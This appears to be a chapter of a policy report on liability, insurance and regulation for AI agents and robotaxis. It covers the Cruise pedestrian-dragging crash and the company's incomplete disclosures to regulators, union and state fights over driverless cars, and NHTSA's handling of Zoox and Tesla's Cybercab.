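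American courts have begun to rule on what AI agents may do, though more often on access than on losses. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, which it did with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the preliminary order on hold. If the judge's reasoning survives, a user's approval won't be enough to protect an agent's maker from legal claims by the websites the agent visits.

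The European Union has gone further in applying product liability to software. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, without proof of negligence. Contract terms can't exclude this liability. Each member state must pass its own law applying the directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Germany published a draft in September 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally has to rely on its older rules, because a directive alone doesn't let one private party sue another.

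But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only people can claim, not companies. Someone whose family photos an agent destroyed could recover the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup existed, but the shop would get nothing for its order records.

### Insurance for AI errors

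Some insurers are leaving these risks out of ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. For some types of policy, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that covers any use of AI.

Insurers worry most that many customers could lose money at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the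 Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI supplier's mistake. Robotaxi fleets have the same problem on a smaller scale, as when seven Waymos entered the same kind of construction zone on one day.

Some insurers now try to limit their risk by having AI tools tested before covering them. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The assessment gives the insurer a baseline, but a much weaker one than miles driven, because an agent that has answered customers' questions well may be given different tasks next month, while Waymo's next million miles will be fairly similar to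 its last million.

### Whether liability slows agents less

Most of an agent's mistakes cause only financial losses, which gives victims fewer ways to sue. American courts often refuse negligence and product claims for such losses and leave the parties to their contract, with its caps on liability. Developers lose this protection when their software contributes to physical harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. If an agent controlling medical equipment or a power supply contributed to an injury, its developer could face a suit much like the one against Tesla.

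Contracts move the cost of agents' mistakes from developers to the businesses that use the agents, and those businesses can decide not to use them. A bank that would owe its customers for every wrong transfer, but could recover only a year's fees from the developer, has good reason to keep a person checking the agent's work. Liability is therefore more likely to delay what companies allow agents to do than to delay the agents' release. With robotaxis, the developer usually runs the service too, so one company makes both decisions.

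Tracing the cause of a failure is harder with AI agents than with cars in some ways and easier in others. When an agent deletes the wrong records, the fault might lie with the model, the program that gave it access, a misleading web page or the user's instructions, and four companies may each blame the others. But an agent can keep a complete log of its commands, and an investigator can often repeat the task on a copy of the system, which is not possible with a road crash. The log is useful only if the injured party can get it. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs needed a specialist to recover what the car had recorded. Under the new European rules, a court can order a company to disclose such evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

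## Cruise in San Francisco: how one crash ended a company's service

Regulators, like courts, depend on evidence that a driverless car's operator usually holds. In October 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, lost its right to run driverless cars in California. One of its cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and state officials believed the company had concealed the dragging from them.

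### All-day service, August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Until then, Cruise could charge for such rides only in parts of the city between 10 pm and 6 am, and Waymo could charge only if a safety driver was in the car. Both could already give free driverless rides all day, so the vote mostly changed which rides they could charge for.

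The city asked the commission to put both approvals on hold. John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, said in the CPUC (2023) press release that there wasn't yet enough data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but that he believed they could make the roads safer. Protesters from the group Safe Street Rebel had been disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Fortune (2023) reported that they complained the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles.

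A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's DMV, whose permit the companies also needed, asked Cruise but not Waymo to halve its fleet while it investigated.

### The crash of 2 October

Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash, and Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials.

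At about 9:29 pm, a woman crossing against a red signal near Fifth and Market Streets paused in the left-hand lane. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. She landed in the right-hand lane, where a Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, 2.9 seconds after the first collision. The Cruise car's software had started to brake and steer away a quarter of a second before it hit her.

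Exponent concluded that this impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Its public report is redacted, so outsiders can't check the whole calculation, but the published figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. The car travelled more than 20 metres between the two collisions, and a hard stop from 18 mph takes about five metres. It could have stopped in time even if it had waited a second and a half after the Nissan hit her before braking. Exponent argued that glare, the car's windscreen pillar or surprise could have delayed a human driver for longer. It also listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor.

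The car's next actions are much harder to excuse. Its lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, off to one side, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not register the spot as a valid place to stop. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

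The car could have gone on for as much as 100 feet, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. It stopped because one wheel, spinning against the woman's leg, was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software interpreted as a faulty wheel sensor. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

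The Nissan's driver therefore caused the first injuries and put the woman in front of the Cruise car. Cruise's software then failed by dragging her, and neither Exponent nor the DMV established how much the dragging added to her injuries.

### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's staff spent the night trying to correct early news stories that implied the Cruise car had hit the woman first. At 12:53 am the company issued a statement that blamed the Nissan and did not mention the dragging, which its staff say they didn't yet know about. The table below lists the events of the next day, 3 October, as Luu's notes and the Quinn Emanuel report describe them.

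| Time | Inside Cruise | With officials |
|---|---|---|
| 3:45 am | An engineer posts that the car drove on after stopping | |
| 6:00 am | More than 100 people join a meeting that discusses the dragging | |
| 6:28 am | Staff get the full 45-second video | |
| 10:30 am | | NHTSA: the video freezes or blacks out, and Cruise doesn't mention the dragging |
| 11:30 am | | DMV and Highway Patrol: more connection trouble, and again no mention |
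| 12:05 to 12:40 pm | Engineers show senior managers a chart of the car's movements | |
| 1:40 pm | | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2:37 pm | | Cruise files a written crash report with NHTSA that leaves out the dragging |
| 3:30 pm | | City transport, police and fire officials see the whole video and ask about the dragging |

The DMV received the full video only on 13 October, and the CPUC only on 19 October. Cruise's ten-day report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal who filed it to include it. Journalists found out about the dragging on their own, and Forbes published the story on 6 October.

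The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the crash video was shown at the 11:30 meeting. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full video, but couldn't determine from its forensic review which version the DMV saw. Both accounts could be true if the connection failed before the dragging was shown. The lawyers considered the question secondary, because Cruise's staff should have described the dragging aloud instead of letting the video "speak for itself".

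Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to mislead regulators. It drew on 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors, but it interviewed no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Some evidence suggested that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging, but a company that planned to hide it would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA the same afternoon. Luu thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If he is right, Cruise's mistake was to behave like an ordinary software company in a business where regulators expect to hear the worst facts first.

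### Penalties and the end of robotaxi funding

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that its cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that the disclosure failures caused it. But the firm hadn't examined whether the cars were safe, and the DMV would still have objected to the dragging even if Cruise had reported it within the hour.

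Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023). In November it recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December it cut 24% of its staff.

The fines that followed were small, and all concerned disclosure. The CPUC fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, a total of $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000. In September 2024, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over the two incomplete crash reports. It also amended four reports on earlier, minor crashes.

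The criminal case went further than Quinn Emanuel had. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise paid $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence of intent than a conviction would be. But bad internet connections alone don't easily explain the false report, because it was written and didn't depend on a connection.

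The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines or the payment. In June 2024 the CPUC left Cruise's passenger permit suspended and gave no date for restoring it, NBC Bay Area reported.

On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It had invested over $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM cited the time and money needed to grow and a more competitive market, and did not mention the crash. It might have left the business anyway, as Ford did when it closed Argo AI without a comparable accident. But by then Cruise had gone more than 13 months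 without carrying the public in driverless cars, and much of the competition GM cited had developed in that time.

### Why Waymo went on growing

KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* noted that the DMV's order covered only Cruise, although Waymo had won its all-day permit in the same vote. The city wanted restrictions on the whole industry, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated a request that the CPUC reverse its "unlimited expansion" of driverless cars. The commission instead let Waymo start charging passengers in Los Angeles in March 2024, and Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June.

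Cruise's handling of the crash can't be the whole explanation, because the DMV had asked Cruise alone to cut its fleet in August, before any dispute about a video. Officials were already having more trouble with Cruise's cars on the street than with Waymo's. Waymo has also had crashes but kept its permit. After one of its cars hit a cyclist in San Francisco in February 2024, the DMV investigated and let the service continue. Waymo's richer owner would have helped it through a long suspension, but that doesn't explain why it never had one.

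California's regulators therefore seem to have judged the companies separately. The law encourages this by giving each company its own permit and holding it responsible for its own statements. Regulators can still restrict a company that has been in good standing. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but left the rest of its service running.

China responded differently when Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan in March 2026, freezing new permits, reportedly for the whole industry, including rivals whose cars had not failed. Baidu was taking bookings again in parts of Wuhan about four months later, whereas Cruise never won back its Californian service. It probably helped Baidu that, unlike in Cruise's case, anyone in Wuhan could see the stalled cars and nobody is known to have accused the company of hiding what they did.

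### How far the public trusts driverless cars

National surveys mostly measure trust in the technology, because their questions about self-driving cars don't name a company. Each year AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks roughly 1,000 adults whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. In January 2023, 68% said they would be afraid, up from 55% a year earlier. In January 2024, three months after the Cruise crash, 66% said they would be afraid and 9% said they would trust the car. The two-point drop in fear is well within the margin of error, so the crash had no visible effect on national opinion. By early 2025, 61% said they would be afraid and 13% said they would trust the car.

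Uber's fatal crash in Tempe seems to have affected public fear of self-driving cars more than the Cruise crash did. AAA found that 63% of American drivers were too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle in late 2017, and 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the Uber crash killed Elaine Herzberg. A Tesla driver using Autopilot also died in March 2018, so the Uber crash may not account for the whole rise. The Cruise crash killed nobody and happened when fear was already high.

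The Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether they would want to ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the opportunity. In 2017, 44% of 4,135 respondents said yes, and in November 2021, 37% of 10,260 did. Almost none of them could have taken such a ride at the time, so most were answering from news stories or imagination.

People elsewhere are wary too. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, about two-thirds of roughly 125,000 people in 121 countries said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver, and just over a quarter said they would. These answers can't be compared directly with AAA's, because people may think a ride is unsafe without being afraid to take it, or be afraid to take a ride they think is safe.

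The market-research company J.D. Power reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated vehicles, compared with about one in five other consumers. Some of this gap must exist because people who are afraid of the cars avoid them. To find out how much a ride changes people's minds, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride.

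San Francisco offers a rough check, because residents see the cars every day whether or not they ride in them. GrowSF, a local political group that favours robotaxis, found that support for them rose from under half of voters in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. Over those two years Cruise stopped operating in the city and Waymo expanded, so residents were increasingly judging the company whose cars had the better record.

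### Attacks on robotaxis

Some people express their distrust by attacking the cars, and such attacks began before paid driverless service did. In 2018 the Arizona Republic counted 21 incidents over two years in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb. People had thrown rocks at Waymo's test vans, slashed a tyre and, in one case, pointed a gun at the safety driver. The cone protests of 2023 were milder, since anyone could remove the cone and the car would work again.

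The best-known attack on a self-driving car hit a Waymo, not a Cruise. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and someone threw a firework inside, which burned the car out. That summer prosecutors charged a man with slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos, and the company sued him for damages. In June 2025 people burned at least five Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and the company stopped serving the area for a time.

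These attacks are a poor measure of what most people think. The Chinatown fire began in a holiday crowd, and the Los Angeles fires began during a protest about something else. An empty car is also an easy target because nobody is inside to fight back or testify, although its cameras may record the attack. Attackers don't seem to care much which company they hit. A robotaxi operator can keep its regulator's confidence by reporting its crashes fully, but it still has to pay for damage by people who object to driverless cars in general.

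## Unions, cities and federal rules: who can stop driverless cars

Attacks on robotaxis have interrupted service only briefly. Keeping driverless cars out of a city altogether requires a legal ban, and in most of the United States cities don't have the power to pass one.

### Federal, state and city powers

The federal government has set vehicle safety standards since 1966, covering such things as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, and states may not set different standards on the same points. States decide who may drive, which cars to register, what the traffic rules are and how much insurance an owner needs. They also decide whether a car may operate without a driver, so Waymo's cars could meet every federal standard and still need California's permits.

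NHTSA, the federal regulator, doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates when a certified car appears not to. No federal standard yet covers how well software has to drive. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, expects the first such standard by the end of the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*.

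Cities usually have the least power. Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017, and California approved Waymo over objections from San Francisco and from San Diego's transit agency. Cities do control their own property. San Francisco owns its airport, and Waymo didn't get a permit to start work there until September 2025, more than a year after it began serving the whole city.

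### Boston, New York and Washington

Opponents have done best in places such as Massachusetts, where state law is still written for cars with drivers, because they only have to prevent it from changing. A 2016 governor's order lets companies test self-driving cars there with a person in the car who can take over. When Waymo sent a few human-driven cars to map Boston in 2025, the state had no law allowing companies to remove that person.

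The City Council held a hearing that July, and members of the Teamsters, a union of about 1.3 million that is strongest among truck and delivery drivers, attended to oppose the company. Some councillors then proposed an ordinance that would have kept driverless services out until an advisory board, with seats for the unions, had studied their effects. It would also have required a "human safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle. At a second hearing in October, blind residents spoke in favour of the cars.

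Ride-hailing drivers in Massachusetts had a particular reason to object, because driverless cars threatened to arrive just as they were organising to bargain with Uber and Lyft. The state's voters had given them the right to unionise in November 2024. The council did not pass the ordinance that year. Waymo wants the state legislature to legalise driverless cars, while the Teamsters want it to require a human operator, and either law could override whatever Boston decides.

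New York State requires a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, except in approved tests, which must have a licensed person in the driver's seat. New York City also requires its own permit for tests. In August 2025 it gave Waymo a permit for up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn, with a specialist at the wheel, and later extended it.

In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to let companies run a limited number of driverless taxis outside New York City, provided they could show local support. Taxi drivers and transport unions opposed the plan even though it left the city out. The legislature could later have extended it to the city, which has roughly 180,000 licensed taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Some of them still owe money on medallions, the city's taxi licences, whose price collapsed after Uber arrived. Hochul withdrew the proposal on 19 February, and her office said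 it did not have enough support, including in the legislature.

Washington, DC, is unusual because its council has most of the powers of both a city and a state, so it can set conditions that Boston could only ask for. In July 2026 more than 80 people and organisations testified at a ten-hour hearing on a bill to allow driverless cars. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, published a revised version in November. It would allow driverless cars and give ride-hailing drivers, and the contractors who maintain the driverless cars, the right to bargain collectively, which federal labour law generally doesn't give independent contractors. According to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), no other city has attempted this combination.

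Allen's bill would limit each company to 200 vehicles and set a deadline for providing wheelchair-accessible ones. The District could also cap the number of cars each remote operator looks after. In February, Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 40 cars, so a cap of ten would require four times as many assistants for its cars in Washington.

| Place | Who decides | Must a person be in the car? | Public driverless rides, early December 2026 |
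|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The state; cities may not add rules | No | Yes |
| California | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | Not with the right permits, except on freeways | Yes |
| Massachusetts | The state, with the city's agreement for tests in Boston | Yes | None known |
| New York | The state; New York City also issues test permits | Yes | None known |
| Washington, DC | The District's council and agencies | Yes, unless the council changes the law | None known |

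### California, where the Teamsters lost

The Teamsters had far more support among legislators in California than in New York and still lost. In 2023 they backed a bill to require a trained human operator in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The state senate passed it by 36 votes to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the DMV already had the authority it needed, and a year later he vetoed a second version. A separate 2024 bill to let cities regulate robotaxis failed in the legislature.

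Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar truck bill in 2025, and Waymo opened in Denver the following year. The different results reflect existing law rather than party, as Newsom, Polis and Hochul are all Democrats. Unions needed a governor's signature to restrict driverless vehicles where they were already legal, while companies needed one to legalize them elsewhere.

Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and lawsuits elsewhere as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use.

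### Jobs, emergencies and accountability

Nobody publishes a count of the drivers whom robotaxis have replaced, but it can be roughly estimated. If a taxi driver completes two trips an hour and works 40 hours a week, Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides would be the work of about 6,250 full-time drivers. The true loss is smaller, because some of those riders would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Robotaxis also create jobs. Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time employees, and Waymo needs people to clean, charge and repair the cars, though a taxi fleet needs some of them too.

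A few thousand jobs is very little in the national labour market, but the unions are worried about what comes next. Far more jobs are in trucking, where about 2.2 million Americans drive heavy lorries. Driverless trucks have barely reduced that number. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Aurora planned to have roughly 200 on the road by the end of 2026. Even if each one did the work of three people, because software doesn't need to sleep, they would replace 600 drivers.

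Supporters reply that trucking can't find enough drivers. The office of Rep. Fong, a California Republican, says the industry was short of 80,000 drivers in 2021 and will be short of more than 160,000 by 2030. These estimates come from the trucking companies themselves and deserve some suspicion. A 2019 study by the economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found that pay and hiring in trucking responded to demand much as in other manual jobs, which suggests that a company short of drivers could get them by paying more. Even if there is a shortage of long-distance truckers, it doesn't help taxi drivers in cities like New York.

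The unions' argument about emergencies has gained support from NHTSA, even though the agency's political leadership wants more driverless cars. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. It said that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Fischer points out that NHTSA named no company and set no standard in the letter. Zoox afterwards recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, The Straits Times reported.

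But the evidence that putting a person back in the car would solve the problem is weaker than the evidence that the problem exists. Someone who sits through months of uneventful trips is likely to stop watching, as the safety driver did in Tempe, and might notice an ambulance late. An operator would be more useful once the car had stopped, because they could speak to a firefighter, move the car or help an injured passenger. Employing one would also cost as much as employing a taxi driver, which removes most of the reason for running a robotaxi. The unions know this, and it makes their demand better at protecting jobs than at preventing crashes.

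One cheaper remedy for the emergency problem is a bill from Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, that would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of being notified. San Francisco's mayor and its fire and police chiefs support the bill, Fischer writes.

Unions say that when a driverless car runs a red light, there is nobody to ticket or take off the road. California has partly addressed this. Since July 2026, police there can send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can use those notices when deciding whether to restrict a permit. Unlike a company, a human driver can lose a licence and an income for a personal mistake. On the other hand, the DMV took every Waymo in California off the freeways with one order, which no court could do to careless human drivers.

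Companies argue mainly that driverless cars are safer, and Waymo's injury record supports them. Disability groups are divided because their members have different needs. Blind people can't drive, and drivers have turned some of them away because of a guide dog. The Justice Department sued Uber over such refusals in September 2025, and Uber disputes the claims. Robotaxis don't refuse guide dogs, but Waymo's Jaguars can't carry someone who stays seated in a wheelchair, so the company sends those riders a van with a human driver. Allen's deadline in Washington is aimed at this gap. Some of the unions' arguments are too, since a driver can also help a frail passenger to the door.

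Road-safety campaigners also disagree. Mothers Against Drunk Driving has worked with Waymo because a driverless car can't have a drunk driver. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told Congress that some of the industry's proposals were "anti-consumer gifts" that would eliminate state and local protections. These positions are compatible, since a person can believe that Waymo's cars prevent injuries and still want states to be able to suspend a company whose cars don't.

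### Cars without steering wheels

Federal law becomes the main obstacle when a company removes the controls a human driver would use. The federal standards assume a driver throughout. The plainest example is the brake standard, which requires that brakes be "activated by means of a foot control". In a 2016 letter to Google's Chris Urmson, NHTSA said it could treat the software as the car's driver, but that Google would still need a new rule or an exemption to omit the foot control.

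An exemption lets a manufacturer build a limited number of cars that don't meet specified standards. Under the part of the law that Zoox used, a manufacturer has to show that meeting the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall. The limit is 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Levin notes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* that GM asked for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel, and never received one.

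In August 2025, Zoox received permission to demonstrate its vehicle, which let it offer free rides, and applied for a commercial exemption. According to The Straits Times, NHTSA approved the exemption on 29 July 2026 and announced it the next day. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 (NHTSA 2026). It was the first for a passenger vehicle built without manual controls, although the delivery company Nuro had received one in 2020 for a small, slow vehicle that carried only goods.

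NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* waives parts of eight standards for Zoox's vehicle, including those on mirrors, brakes, windscreen wipers and crash protection. Wipers and defrosters let a driver see out, and the vehicle has no human driver.

NHTSA will authorise Zoox's operations in steps as the software matures, and can withdraw the exemption. Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles run, report events such as stopping in the wrong place on a road, and keep its remote operators in the United States. It can't sell the vehicles to the public. It still needed permits from both of California's regulators before it could charge fares there, Levin wrote.

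NHTSA now has more control over Zoox's small fleet than over Waymo's 4,488 vehicles, because Waymo starts with ordinary cars that keep their steering wheels and pedals and so need no exemption. The agency can order Waymo to recall a defective car, but Waymo doesn't need its permission to start service in a new city.

### Tesla's certification of the Cybercab

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard instead of asking for an exemption, and began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026) and announced it on 4 September, the date given in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification relied on the company's own decision that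 some standards don't apply to the car.

Less than two weeks later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer its questions under oath, with as much as $139 million in penalties at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The order contained 21 requests. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) describes several of them, including one about the missing foot brake and another about whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them, which could violate a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

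Tesla responded to NHTSA about the Cybercab's safety by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to keep almost all of the response confidential. The public file contains a 30-page guide for emergency crews and nothing on how the brakes comply with safety standards, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's lawyers can still require a public version. The agency hasn't said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

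Outsiders therefore have to guess at Tesla's argument, which may be that a rule about a driver's foot has no meaning in a car with no driver. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, told Reuters he didn't think any reasonable interpretation would let the Cybercab comply. The 2016 letter to Google supports his view. Tesla's best hope may be that NHTSA shares its aim of removing the pedal. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency proposed in June to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and it seems very unlikely to fight for years over a pedal it considers unnecessary.

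NHTSA says it wants to finish its eight rule changes in the coming months, but Primary Ignition, a little-known site, says the brake rule is unlikely to take effect before 2028. Until the new rule takes effect, the old standard applies, as the agency pointed out when it announced the audit.

Tesla has good commercial reasons to avoid the exemption route. Texas had registered 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of November, so a cap of 2,500 a year would start to limit Tesla within months if production grew as planned. Lars Moravy, a Tesla engineering chief, has said that the cap wouldn't apply to the Cybercab. An exemption on Zoox's terms would also prevent Tesla from selling the car to the customers who expect delivery in December.

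If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could challenge the decision in court or apply late for an exemption. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an interim rule issued with the Zoox decision lets the agency's administrator choose to extend an exemption to vehicles built before it starts. Either way, some Cybercabs might have to stay off the road for a while, including any that customers had already bought.

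### Bills that would override the states

The industry would prefer that Congress settle the questions of missing controls and state laws. The SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers build cars without steering wheels and would override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted no, though she said she expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In July Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, and for an end to "restrictive deployment caps".

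Congress has gone further on trucks. In May the House transport committee voted 62–2 for a five-year transport bill with a federal framework for driverless trucks (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026; despite the title, only the committee had passed it). The framework would override state laws that require a human driver in Level 4 trucks, including the bill that Newsom vetoed twice, had he signed it. The unions did get a provision requiring a person to ride in trucks that carry hazardous materials and in vehicles that mainly carry children.

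The truck bill would not by itself put any new vehicles on the road. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that the transport department would first have two years to write a safety standard, and that courts would still decide who pays after a crash. Manufacturers would certify their own trucks, as Tesla did with the Cybercab, but would have to support the certification with a written safety case.

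Neither bill is known to have become law. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That probably makes a sweeping override of state law less likely, since unions have more influence with Democrats and the February vote was close. The truck framework could still pass, since almost every Democrat on the committee supported it.

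### How opponents can limit software agents

A company doesn't need a street permit to release a software agent, so no agency in Boston or Albany can keep the agent out by doing nothing. Opponents have to win a restriction, as the Teamsters had to in California, and then enforce it against employers and sellers one at a time.

Bargaining agreements are one way to restrict automation. The journalists' union at Politico had a contract that required 60 days' notice before management introduced AI that would substantially affect their work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico published live AI summaries of political events and offered subscribers a tool that generated policy reports. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that both uses of AI broke the contract. Such contracts do constrain employers, but only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to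 a union, and Politico's contract doesn't bind rival publishers that have no union.

Professional licensing applies more widely, because it covers everyone who offers a service in a state. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Licensed therapists may use it for scheduling and notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients for them, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. However, the law is easier to apply to a company that advertises an AI therapist than to a person who tells a general chatbot about their divorce. A ban on driverless cars in Manhattan would be easier to enforce, because the cars are visible.

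States can also require a person to make a particular decision. Since 1 July 2026, Arizona has required a doctor to individually review any claim that a health insurer wants to refuse as medically unnecessary, and the doctor may not rely solely on software's recommendation. This is the closest software equivalent of a human operator in the car, and it may have the same weakness if a doctor has to review hundreds of claims a day.

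Congress may also override some state AI laws. A draft House bill would block, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models but leave alone state rules on how people use them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Illinois and Arizona laws are about use, so they would presumably survive. The SELF DRIVE Act, by contrast, targets the rules that determine whether a driverless car may operate at all.

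AI agents have spread fastest in programming, where workers have very little of this protection. No state requires a licence to write ordinary software, and few programmers have a union contract.

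## Coding agents since 2025: how fast they spread and how reliable they are

A programmer almost anywhere with an internet connection can start using a coding agent on the day of its release, whereas a robotaxi company has to build its service separately in each place it operates. This explains much of the difference in how fast the two have spread.

### What a new city costs and what a new user costs

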